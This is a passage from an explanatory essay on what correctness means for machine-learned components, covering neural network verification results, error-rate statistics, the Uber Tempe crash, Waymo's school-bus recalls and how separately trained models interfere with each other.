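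A counterexample shows that the network violates the property, but engineers still have to work out which of them is wrong. Proofs don't make a network correct either. It could satisfy all ten properties in the test set and still recommend a left turn where the table favours a right turn, if no property covers that situation. But a proved property holds without exception in the region it covers, so engineers can use it in the composition rule.

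Engineers can also verify a combination directly. In one set of competition problems, researchers merged a controller, a model of the system it controls and a "safety certificate" (a network that marks which states are safe) into a single network. The verifiers had to check that every state marked safe satisfies the safety constraints, and that the system never leaves those states once it is in them. The winning verifier proved this for six of the twelve merged networks and refuted it for the other six. Such a proof covers the interaction between the parts, but only as far as the model of the controlled system is accurate. These networks are also tiny, with at most about 4,000 parameters.

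### Local robustness

For images, verifiers mostly check local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an image if it gives the same label to every version of that image in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount ε. An ε of 2/255 allows each colour value to change by up to two steps on the usual 256-level scale.

A robust output is stable but not necessarily correct. For example, a classifier that labels every image a stop sign is perfectly robust. Showing correctness also requires someone to supply the right label for the original image, and the small changes must not alter what the image shows. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and whose labels a verifier proves stable. Ladner and colleagues include a classifier for small photographs that labels 83.5% of the test images correctly and has a certified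 accuracy of 66.0% at an ε of 2/255. For another 6.6% of the images, the verifier reached no result within 1,000 seconds. A similar network, trained for an ε of 8/255, labels only 57.2% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

So the proof establishes correctness only in a small neighbourhood around each labelled photograph. A new photograph will almost never fall within two steps of a test image at every pixel. A verifier could check the new photograph's own neighbourhood, but nobody has labelled it, so the result would again show only stability. The developers can expect about 66% of new photographs from the same source to pass the full test, but this is still an error rate, even though it is based on thousands of proofs.

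One set of problems in the competition concerns a text classifier that should recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Researchers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all their lists, and the verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Together with similar problems about medical questions, this made 1,080 instances, of which the best tools proved 418 and refuted 662. Even a successful proof does not guarantee that the next user's wording will fall inside the box, because the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

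### What verifiers can handle now

The table gives results for α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition. "Unsettled" counts the cases where it ran out of time or gave no answer.

| Task | Parameters per network | Kind of property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | limits on the advice in given situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
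| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | robustness, monotonicity, expected ranges | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | bounded error, monotonicity | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 138 million | local robustness | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classification (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |

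The database networks come closest to full correctness. Some of them predict where a record sits. The true position of every record is known, so the property can require each prediction to fall within a set distance of it. Monotonicity means that a larger input never gives a smaller output, which resembles the requirement that diabetes risk must not fall as the period gets longer.

The difficulty of proving a network's properties depends on its design as well as its size. The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allowed changes to every pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but the winner settled only 61.5% of their cases. They use the same basic design as language models, with operations more complicated than a cutoff at zero. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 cases, but Ladner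 and colleagues caution that this set contains almost no false properties, so it would not expose a verifier that reports false properties as proved. Language models in everyday use have billions of parameters, and nobody has written a property to prove for most of what they do.

Verifiers are software and have bugs too. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a counterexample; the winner did so once. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition does not yet require tools to produce proofs that another program can check. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors in the main track. Its makers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

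### Estimating an error rate

Measuring an error rate requires no written property, only someone who can judge each output. The resulting claim takes the form "wrong on at most a share e of inputs from distribution D, with 95% confidence". A component that has passed N independent trials without an error may still have a positive error rate, so the evaluator has to estimate how large that rate could plausibly be.

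If the true error rate is p, the probability of N clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^N. In *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, Cook (2010) finds the largest p for which such a run has at least a 5% chance by solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/N, a result called the rule of three. After 100 clean trials, the exact bound is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%.

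The statistician Hanley published the rule in 1983 in "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?", and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to every practising surgeon. By this rule, a surgeon whose first 30 patients had no complications can rule out only complication rates above about 10%.

The rule requires many trials when errors are rare. To support a bound of one error in a million, developers need about three million error-free trials, or about 4.7 million if one error occurs, and someone has to judge every output. The tr

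ial inputs must also come from the distribution the component will meet in use, because the trials give no evidence about kinds of input they left out. If developers retrain the component, the old trials no longer count, because they tested a different function.

### Why error rates compose badly

Suppose a system has eighteen learned components, as Baidu's Apollo does, and each is right 99% of the time. If their errors are independent, all eighteen are right on 0.99^18 of the inputs, or about 83.5%. However the errors are related, the chance that at least one component is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, 18%, so all eighteen are right at least 82% of the time. If they all fail on exactly the same inputs, the figure is 99%. Where real models fall in this range has to be measured.

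The arithmetic also removes much of the benefit of testing components separately. Suppose engineers want 95% confidence that all eighteen are right on 99% of inputs. Without knowing how the errors are related, they must hold each component to an error rate of 1%/18, or about 0.056%. All eighteen confidence statements must also be true together, so each may have only a 5%/18 chance of being wrong. The same derivation then gives about 10,600 clean trials per component, or about 190,000 in all. Testing the assembled system to the same standard takes about 300 clean trials, although each may cost much more if it involves driving a car. Even after replacing just one component, engineers would need fewer trials to retest the whole system than to test the new part alone.

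Both the 83.5% and the 82% assume that each component keeps its error rate on the inputs it receives from the others. Suppose 2% of a vision model's test images show dusk, and the model misreads half of those but reads all the others correctly. Its error rate is 1%. If a simpler model is then placed in front to handle the easy images and forward the rest, 40% of the images the vision model receives might show dusk. Its error rate would then be 20%, although the model has not changed.

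If no kind of input is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the error rate in use is at most k times the error rate in the test. Here dusk became 20 times as common and the error rate rose from 1% to 20%, the most this bound allows. Engineers need to know k to use the bound, and there is no finite k if an input that never occurred in the test occurs in use.

A system can also do better than the calculated 82%, because a later component can correct an earlier one. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one video frame but finds the same person in the frames before and after, a component that tracks people over time can fill the gap. A system can also fail when every component meets its requirements, as happened when the Mars Polar Lander crashed. So 82% is a lower limit on how often all the components are right, and the system as a whole may succeed more or less often than that.

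### Single answers and consistent answers

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. A score of 97% may therefore describe a component that always fails on 3% of the questions, or a quite different one that fails on each question 3% of the time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 18 models answer easy questions correctly, and how consistently. The benchmark has 544 prompts that most people find easy, in 136 families of four close variants. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and given several tries they could solve every family. The researchers also scored consistency, counting a family only if the model answered all four variants correctly four times each, as Faisal (2026) explains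 in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. By that measure, the five models' average fell to 85.8%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, and the weakest reached 18.6%.

If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were spread independently over the prompts and tries, it would get all 16 answers right in about 61% of families. The actual figure is 85.8%, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. The models sometimes succeed on those families too, so they are unreliable there rather than incapable. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

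None of these percentages is an error rate for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had failed in four tries. Human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal. Still, the gap is a reason for caution when using a single-try score to make calculations about a longer task. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with such a score could fail most tasks that have many steps. At 97% per step, a model would fail most tasks of 23 or more steps if the errors are independent and nothing corrects them. If errors cluster as they do in the exam, many long tasks would succeed, but tasks that repeatedly involve one of the model's weaknesses would fail far more often than the average suggests.

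### How much of correctness is left

A proved property provides part of what "correct" means in conventional engineering, and for that part it is just as strong a guarantee. It holds on every input in its region, engineers can rely on it when they design other components, and investigators can use it after an accident. If two aircraft collide in a situation where the network provably never gives a certain kind of bad advice, investigators can rule out that advice as the cause. How much of correctness can be proved depends on how much of the required behavior people can write down. That share is substantial for the collision-avoidance and database networks, small for image classifiers, and close to nothing for language models at present.

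People can measure an error rate for almost any component whose outputs they can judge, but it is a much weaker substitute for correctness than a proved property, because no single output can violate it. A component with an error rate of at most 1% is still within its limit when one of its errors causes a crash. If staying within an error rate counted as being individually correct, almost every accident involving learned components would count as one in which every component worked correctly, even a crash where a vision model missed a truck. Leveson's class of component interaction accidents would then no longer distinguish accidents caused by interactions from those caused by a component's error.

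## Inputs that nobody could list in advance

A component can have a clear task and still meet inputs that nobody thought of. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and people watching a video of such an encounter would rarely disagree about what the car should have done. In the notation of the composition rule, the relation R is mostly clear, but P, the set of permitted inputs, is hard to specify. The camera image also depends on the sun, the rain, the angle of approach and whatever else is on the road, so no engineer can list all the images to expect. A car on a public road also has to do something with every image it gets, whereas a tax program can reject a return that lists minus two children.

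### Domains described in words

Developers limit the problem by stating an operational design domain, the conditions under which they intend a system to work. In the 2016 policy that introduced the term, the US government asked developers to specify a speed range, types of road, a geographic area and environmental conditions. In 2018, for example, Uber restricted its self-driving test cars in Tempe, Arizona, to mapped routes on urban and rural roads, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow. It set no limits on lighting, so the cars could drive at night.

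The claim that a component is correct within its domain is weak, because the domain is described in words and the component receives pixels. Countless images fit "an urban road on a dry night", and nobody can check that a test set covers them. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten practitioners, most of them from the car and telecommunications industries. Six described a lack of requirements for how varied or complete the data should be. One developer said that the design domain "of course" translates into data requirements, but also asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow.

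Text inputs can't be listed in advance either. A company can restrict a language model to questions about its products, but customers can word those questions however they like and paste in whatever they want.

The system also has to detect when it leaves its domain. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, gives the example of a car designed only for freeways, daylight and good weather. The car can get its position from satellites, but it may need a camera and a trained network to recognise fog. If the network fails to recognise fog, the car keeps driving in conditions it wasn't designed for. Any guarantee that holds only within the domain therefore depends on a second learned component, which also has an error rate.

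Even inside the domain, the inputs in use can differ from those in training, which is called distribution shift. The National Academies list three causes. The training data may cover parts of the domain poorly, they may come from a simulation that differs from reality, or rare cases may become common, as when a hospital with many rural patients adopts a system trained at a university hospital. The vision model for which dusk images were 20 times as common in use as in testing is an example of the third.

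Developers can add a novelty detector, a component that raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. But a network learns to represent only what its training task requires. One trained to tell cars from trucks may not have learned to represent whether a vehicle is upright, so an overturned truck might not trigger the alarm. Training the detector on examples of new objects also creates a paradox, because developers who have such examples will usually want to train the main network on them, and then the objects are no longer new.

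### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo with Uber's own driving system, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was inside its domain, on a mapped route and a dry, lit road, at no more than 45 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table shows how the software labelled the woman and where it predicted she would go.

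| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
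| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

At least some of the labels were wrong by ordinary human judgement, since nobody would call the woman a vehicle. "Bicycle" is arguable for someone pushing one, and "other" was the label for unknown objects. But the developers of a system at this stage expect some wrong labels, so a few seconds of them would not have made the classifier exceed any realistic limit on its error rate.

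The path predictor estimated where an object would go from the usual goal of objects with that label and from the object's earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It also assigned no goal to anything labelled "other" and assumed that such an object would stay where it was. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, and her successive positions would have shown this under any label. Uber's design required the path predictor to discard those positions, so the predictor was correct according to the design and wrong only according to the design's purpose.

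This part of the crash looks like an interaction failure, because changing the labels and discarding the positions would each have done less harm without the other. A test that scored labels one frame at a time could have missed the problem, and so could a test that ran the path predictor on steadily labelled objects.

The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software could extrapolate such a person's path from their speed, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. No component broke a requirement, because no requirement covered this case. As with the Mars Polar Lander, only validation could have found the gap. It was easy to foresee, though. Uber trained its test-car operators to expect jaywalkers, the operators had encountered them during testing, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

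The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms and to let the operator take over, but it did not alert the operator when this pause began. After the pause, it was to brake firmly only if that could still prevent the collision, and otherwise to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, which it did. Removing the pause alone would not have been enough, because Uber also capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Under those limits, full braking takes 1.4 seconds to develop, longer than the time that was left.

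The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo had foreseen this interaction and prevented it by disabling Volvo's system, which also removed a backup. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. In these simulations, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 variants and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

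The human operator was supposed to watch the road, but was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds until one second before impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and it rarely checked the videos of operators at work.

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Only the operator clearly broke a written rule, Uber's ban on phone use. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. A search for departures from specification would have found only the operator. But Uber's technical repairs went mostly to parts that had worked as designed. After the repairs, the software kept an object's positions when its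 label changed, allowed for jaywalking, and braked without a pause, and the Volvo system stayed on.

Uber reported that in a simulation of the crash, the revised software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. The engineers already knew which case the software had to handle, so this result is poor evidence about cases they did not know. The crash is also poor evidence about how often current systems fail, because the car was a 2018 prototype and its makers reversed several of its worst design choices within the year. The crash does show how other parts, each following its design, can turn a learned component's ordinary mistakes into a fatal accident. It is a weaker example of an unforeseeable input than people may assume, because anyone could have listed "pedestrian outside a crosswalk", even though nobody could have listed every way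 such a person might appear to the sensors.

### How safety standards treat a hazard with nothing broken

The main safety standard for electronics in cars, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. It fits learned components badly. One engineer told Heyn and colleagues that the standard sets an acceptable number of faults per hour for hardware but gives no failure rates for software, and instead regulates how software is developed. Half of the ten interviewees said that the safety standards in use at their companies gave no suitable guidance for machine learning.

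ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that occur although nothing is broken. It attributes them to a "functional insufficiency", either in the specification, which leaves out something the system needs to handle, or in performance, where the system cannot do a specified task well enough. In Tempe, the missing provision for jaywalkers was an insufficiency of specification, and the unstable labels were an insufficiency of performance. The distinction lets engineers treat both as safety problems without first deciding whether any component was incorrect.

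The standard also sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Engineers address the known hazardous situations by changing the design or restricting the domain. They search for the unknown ones using simulation, random variation and long test drives, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small. This argument replaces correctness on every permitted input, and its strength depends on the quality of the search.

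ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage training and test data as carefully as code, and keep monitoring the component after release. It addresses some of the complaints about missing guidance in the earlier interviews by Heyn and colleagues, but it cannot supply a list of every input the component will encounter.

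The National Academies, writing about safety-critical systems in general, also treat the training data as a learned component's specification, and add that it "will always be incomplete". Safety then depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples will get a response between theirs. This assumption is risky for inputs unlike the examples, as shown by the 50 copies of one image classifier that diverged on pixelated photographs. The National Academies also find that novelty detectors depend on assumptions about future novelties, which nobody can check before deployment. They conclude that current learned components don't meet safety-critical standards, because training sacrifices accuracy on rare events for accuracy on common ones.

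The remedies in the report mostly concern the system around the component. Engineers should divide the domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a crosswalk, and set a separate accuracy target for each, because an overall average could hide poor results on hard roads. A separate team should collect the test data. Each component should output an estimate of its uncertainty, and the system should act on it. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down, and if the object is new and looks able to move, the car should keep well away from it. Uber's software did nearly the opposite by treating everything labelled "other" as stationary.

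This advice seems sound, and hedging in particular needs no list of inputs. But people write the catalogue in advance, so it can leave out whatever they fail to imagine. The report therefore also calls for an "outer loop", in which developers collect new cases during operation and retrain the system on them.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has run such a loop on a large scale. On 22 September 2025, one of its cars in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its lights flashing and stop arm out, then drove around the bus near children who were getting off. In October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo announced a recall in December.

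Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to two parts of the software. One was a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, which had caused no trouble of this kind before. The other was a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, which Waymo introduced in a release of 20 August and rolled out widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes computed that the waiting car was blocking the school bus, and the older feature then moved the car out of the way. The new input was a prediction from within the software that the older feature had not previously received in this situation, although Waymo was already familiar with the law and with school buses.

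Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations from the fault and no collisions. It believed the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after the company said it had made the updates.

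In another Austin incident, the software was right to stop, but the remote human assistant who served as its backup when it was uncertain gave the wrong answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent the assistant a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

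In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). If so, the problem has become much rarer, though this took several months longer than expected from the original repair.

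### Whether larger fleets solve the problem

One reply is that the set of unseen cases shrinks as companies train on more varied data and drive more miles. NHTSA put Waymo's driverless total at 100 million miles in July 2025, growing by about two million a week. By August 2026 the total had passed 200 million, with tens of billions more in simulation, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*.

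If a kind of situation occurs on average once in M miles, independently of earlier occurrences, the chance that a fleet has never met it after N miles is about e^(−N/M). For a situation that occurs once in 100 million miles, this chance is 37% after 100 million miles and 14% after 200 million. For one that occurs once in a billion miles, it is still 82% after 200 million. More driving therefore soon exposes a fleet to most moderately rare situations, but to few of the rarest. The remaining danger depends on how many kinds of very rare situation there are, which nobody knows. Simulation can help with those that somebody can imagine, and Waymo concedes that finding every rare case on the road is impossible.

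Miles driven before a software change are also weaker evidence about the software after it. At two million miles a week, the release with the school-bus fault drove very roughly 15 million miles before it was replaced, with about one citation per 1.25 million miles. The previous 100 million miles did not reveal the fault because the older feature had not yet run with the new prediction method. By the rule of three, even a first week without an incident could not have ruled out a fault this frequent.

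Waymo's recalls in 2026 suggest that the main difficulty at present is the variety within familiar situations, and what the rest of the software does once the car has detected one, rather than unseen situations. In May, Waymo recalled cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In June, it recalled 3,871 units for driving into freeway construction zones. In November, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice on the same day, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). California had barred the cars from freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). Any driving instructor could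 have listed these situations in advance, and Waymo's own account of its lessons uses police hand signals as an example of what its vision-language models help with.

The strongest evidence for the fleet argument concerns whole vehicles. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo said in December 2025 that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The comparison is the company's own, and its accuracy depends on matching the roads and conditions in which people and robots drive. But even a much smaller advantage would be a good reason to prefer the cars to human drivers. We would still learn little from it about any one component. The school-bus fault caused no collisions, so a record of injury crashes could not have revealed it.

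## How separately trained models interfere with each other

Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after engineers replaced one part of the software, but the part that malfunctioned was one they had not changed. Ten years earlier, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers, described a similar pattern as a general weakness of learned systems. The paper summarized the pattern as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and called it entanglement.

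Entanglement can occur even inside a single model. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms. If the floor areas in the data are unreliable, training gives more weight to the rooms. If someone later supplies accurate floor areas and retrains the model, the weight on the rooms falls, even though the room counts haven't changed. Suppose the floor areas instead come from another model, which reads them off building plans. Improving that model changes how the price model works, so the two models are entangled.

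### How a model learns another model's errors

When one model's output is used as another model's input, the first model is upstream and the second is downstream. Engineers usually train the downstream model by running the upstream model on many examples and pairing its outputs with the final results they want. These pairs don't show which upstream outputs were right. If the upstream model makes consistent errors, the downstream model learns to correct for them because doing so lowers the loss.

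Suppose a depth model always reports 90% of the true distance, and a car should start braking 30 metres from an obstacle. A braking model trained on these readings learns to brake at a reading of 27, so the car brakes at the right distance. Then somebody corrects the depth model to report true distances. The braking model still brakes at a reading of 27, so the car now starts braking three metres too late. If programmers had instead written the braking component to a specification that its inputs would be true distances, the same correction could only have helped or exposed a definite bug in their code.

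Sculley and colleagues warn of this case, in which a model was trained on a badly calibrated input and someone later corrects the input without announcing it. Retraining the braking model would solve the problem, but its owners have to know about the change. Often they don't, because teams pick up another team's predictions from a log file without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues suggest freezing a copy of the upstream model until the downstream team has tested the new version. The frozen copy then goes out of date, and somebody has to maintain both versions.

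Some teams create the dependence on purpose. If they have a model for one problem and need one for a slightly different problem, they may train a small second model to correct the first model's output, and later a third to correct the second's. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade. It can end in a deadlock, in which improving any one of the models makes the whole system worse.

Models can also become entangled when none of them receives another's output. Suppose three models vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong on a separate 10% of inputs. At least two are right on every input, so the vote is never wrong. Then somebody improves one model so that it errs on only 5% of inputs, but another model is also wrong on each of those. The vote is now wrong 5% of the time, even though the improved model makes half as many errors as before.

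Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and measured none of this.

### Perfecting a captioning system one part at a time

Engineers would normally have to build a better component before they could measure how much it would help. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, avoided this by paying people to correct a component's output by hand. They studied an image captioning system with three separately trained models. A visual detector listed the words it recognised in a photograph, from a vocabulary of 1,000, and gave each a confidence score. A language model wrote 500 likely sentences from those words, without access to the photograph. A reranker then compared the sentences with the photograph and chose one.

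For 1,000 photographs, online workers added words to the detector's list and removed others, struck out sentences that made no sense or read badly, and picked the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers put the corrected outputs back into the running system, and workers rated the final captions from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most raters gave it a 4 or 5.

| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
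| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, activity words only | 57.1% |
| Detector, object words only | 69.1% |
| Detector, all words | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three models | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to be the best place to start, but correcting the reranker helped more. Correcting the activity words alone made the captions slightly worse, and correcting all the detector's words helped less than correcting the objects alone. These two differences amount to about ten photographs in 1,000 and could be due to chance. Another plausible cause is that the language model, with the right verbs in its list, sometimes wrote sentences such as "A woman holding an office". The average rating for language fell from 4.51 to 4.43.

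Correcting a component's output can make the system's final output worse, as happened with one photograph. The detector listed "teddy", "bear", "wearing", "keyboard", "glasses" (with a confidence of only 0.63) and "computer", although there was no computer. The system's caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer." People then removed "computer" and passed on the remaining words with full confidence. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear on a keyboard, because the language model rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and added a person. Kästner and colleagues think the greater emphasis on "glasses" probably changed the outcome, though they admit that a causal explanation is hard to give.

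Over the whole set, the interference was modest. Correcting the three models separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, a total of 27.5, while correcting them together gained 29.1. Nushi and colleagues did not retrain the later models on the corrected outputs. A language model trained on accurate word lists might have handled the glasses correctly, so their results don't show whether retraining would remove the problem.

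### Improvements that survive no retraining

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls an improvement self-defeating when engineers replace a model with one that does better on its own test, but at least one downstream model then does worse, even after they retrain that downstream model on the new outputs. The braking example does not qualify, because retraining fixes the problem.

To find out how this can happen, they split the downstream model's error into three terms. Consider four values of the average loss on the final output:

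- L0 is the lowest loss that any model could reach from the system's original inputs.
- L1 is the lowest that any downstream model could reach when it has to work with this upstream model's output.
- L2 is the lowest that a downstream model of the type the engineers chose could reach.
- L3 is the loss of the downstream model they actually got from training.

The avoidable loss is then L3 − L0 = (L1 − L0) + (L2 − L1) + (L3 − L2). Wu and colleagues call these terms the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. If a better upstream model makes the final output worse, at least one of them must have grown.

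The upstream error grows when the new model's output contains less of the information the downstream task needs. An image model may get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs with nearly the same numbers. A downstream model that uses those numbers to tell a poodle from a beagle then lacks the information to do so.

The approximation error grows when the upstream model's output contains the necessary information but the downstream model is too simple to use it. Suppose the upstream model places each example as a point on a plane, and the downstream model draws a straight line between two classes. An improved upstream model may put every point closer to its true position but leave the classes separable only by a curve. If the engineers allow curves, the estimation error can grow instead, because the right curve may be more complicated than the previous boundary and there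 may be too few training examples to find it.

Engineers can reduce the approximation error with a more flexible model and the estimation error with more data. Neither helps with the upstream error.

### When two suppliers depend on each other

If a downstream model w has two suppliers, u and v, the upstream error also includes a compatibility error, which measures how much worse the final output is because v is not the best possible partner for u. Changing u changes which partner would be best, so v can become a poor partner even if v itself does not change.

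A system with four equally likely inputs shows this. Model w sees only the outputs of u and v.

| Input | u should output | u outputs | v outputs | w must output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Model u is wrong on c, so its accuracy is 75%. Model w receives the pair (1,1) for a, (1,0) for b and c, and (0,0) for d. It can be right every time by answering 1 for a, 0 for b and c, and 1 for d.

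Correcting u raises its accuracy to 100%, but w then receives (0,0) for both c and d. It must give the same answer to both, while c requires 0 and d requires 1, so it gets one wrong and its best accuracy falls to 75%. Retraining w, giving it more data or making it larger can't change this. The compatibility error rises from 0 to 25 percentage points because the corrected u needs v to distinguish c from d, and v doesn't.

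The system had worked only because of a mistake in u. If u and v had come with specifications, an engineer could have compared the specifications with w's task beforehand and seen that c and d would look alike. Without specifications, and with w scoring 100%, nobody had any reason to notice that w had learned to rely on the mistake.

### A test with cars and pedestrians

The four-input system is artificial, so Wu and colleagues also tested the kind of system a self-driving car might use. Two cameras side by side photograph the road. The closer a point is, the more it shifts between the two pictures. The distance to the point equals a constant divided by this shift, which is called the disparity. One model estimates the disparities, a short hand-written program turns them into points in space, and separately trained detectors look for cars and pedestrians among the points.

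The original disparity model was trained to minimise distance error. The replacement was trained to minimise disparity error, and it lowered the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. Wu and colleagues then retrained two detector designs on the replacement's output. The table gives their average precision in three dimensions, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. The last column shows the same detectors' scores with perfect disparities.

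| Detector | Original | Replacement | Perfect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Car detection got worse because most cars are fairly far away, where the replacement was less accurate. Its disparity error fell from 1.32 to about 1.2 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to about 1.2 beyond that. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss in detection to the upstream error. The drop of about one point could be partly chance because each figure is a single score, though both detector designs show it.

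The loss for pedestrians needs another explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the replacement was better. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the replacement made the distant ones noisier. Wu and colleagues think this noise made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like, which would be a downstream error. To check, they trained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only. Point-RCNN then scored 30.53 with the original disparity model and 34.20 with the replacement, so the upgrade helped. However, 34.20 is slightly below the 34.42 it had reached with the original model and all the training data.

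In Wu and colleagues' tests, the replacement barely changed Frustum PointNet's score in three dimensions, but it lowered the score for the same detections viewed from above, as on a map, from 50.49 to 48.29. When Frustum PointNet was trained only on nearby pedestrians, the replacement raised both scores.

It seems fair to object that the replacement was never really better, since it improved only by a measure that the car detector did not need. But the engineers would have had to know beforehand which measure mattered. Disparity error is a reasonable way to score a disparity model, and no specification required giving distant points more weight. The last column shows that a large enough improvement would have helped every detector, by 19 to 28 points. In this respect the driving system differs from the four-input example, where a perfect u caused the damage.

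### Replacing the language model in a pipeline

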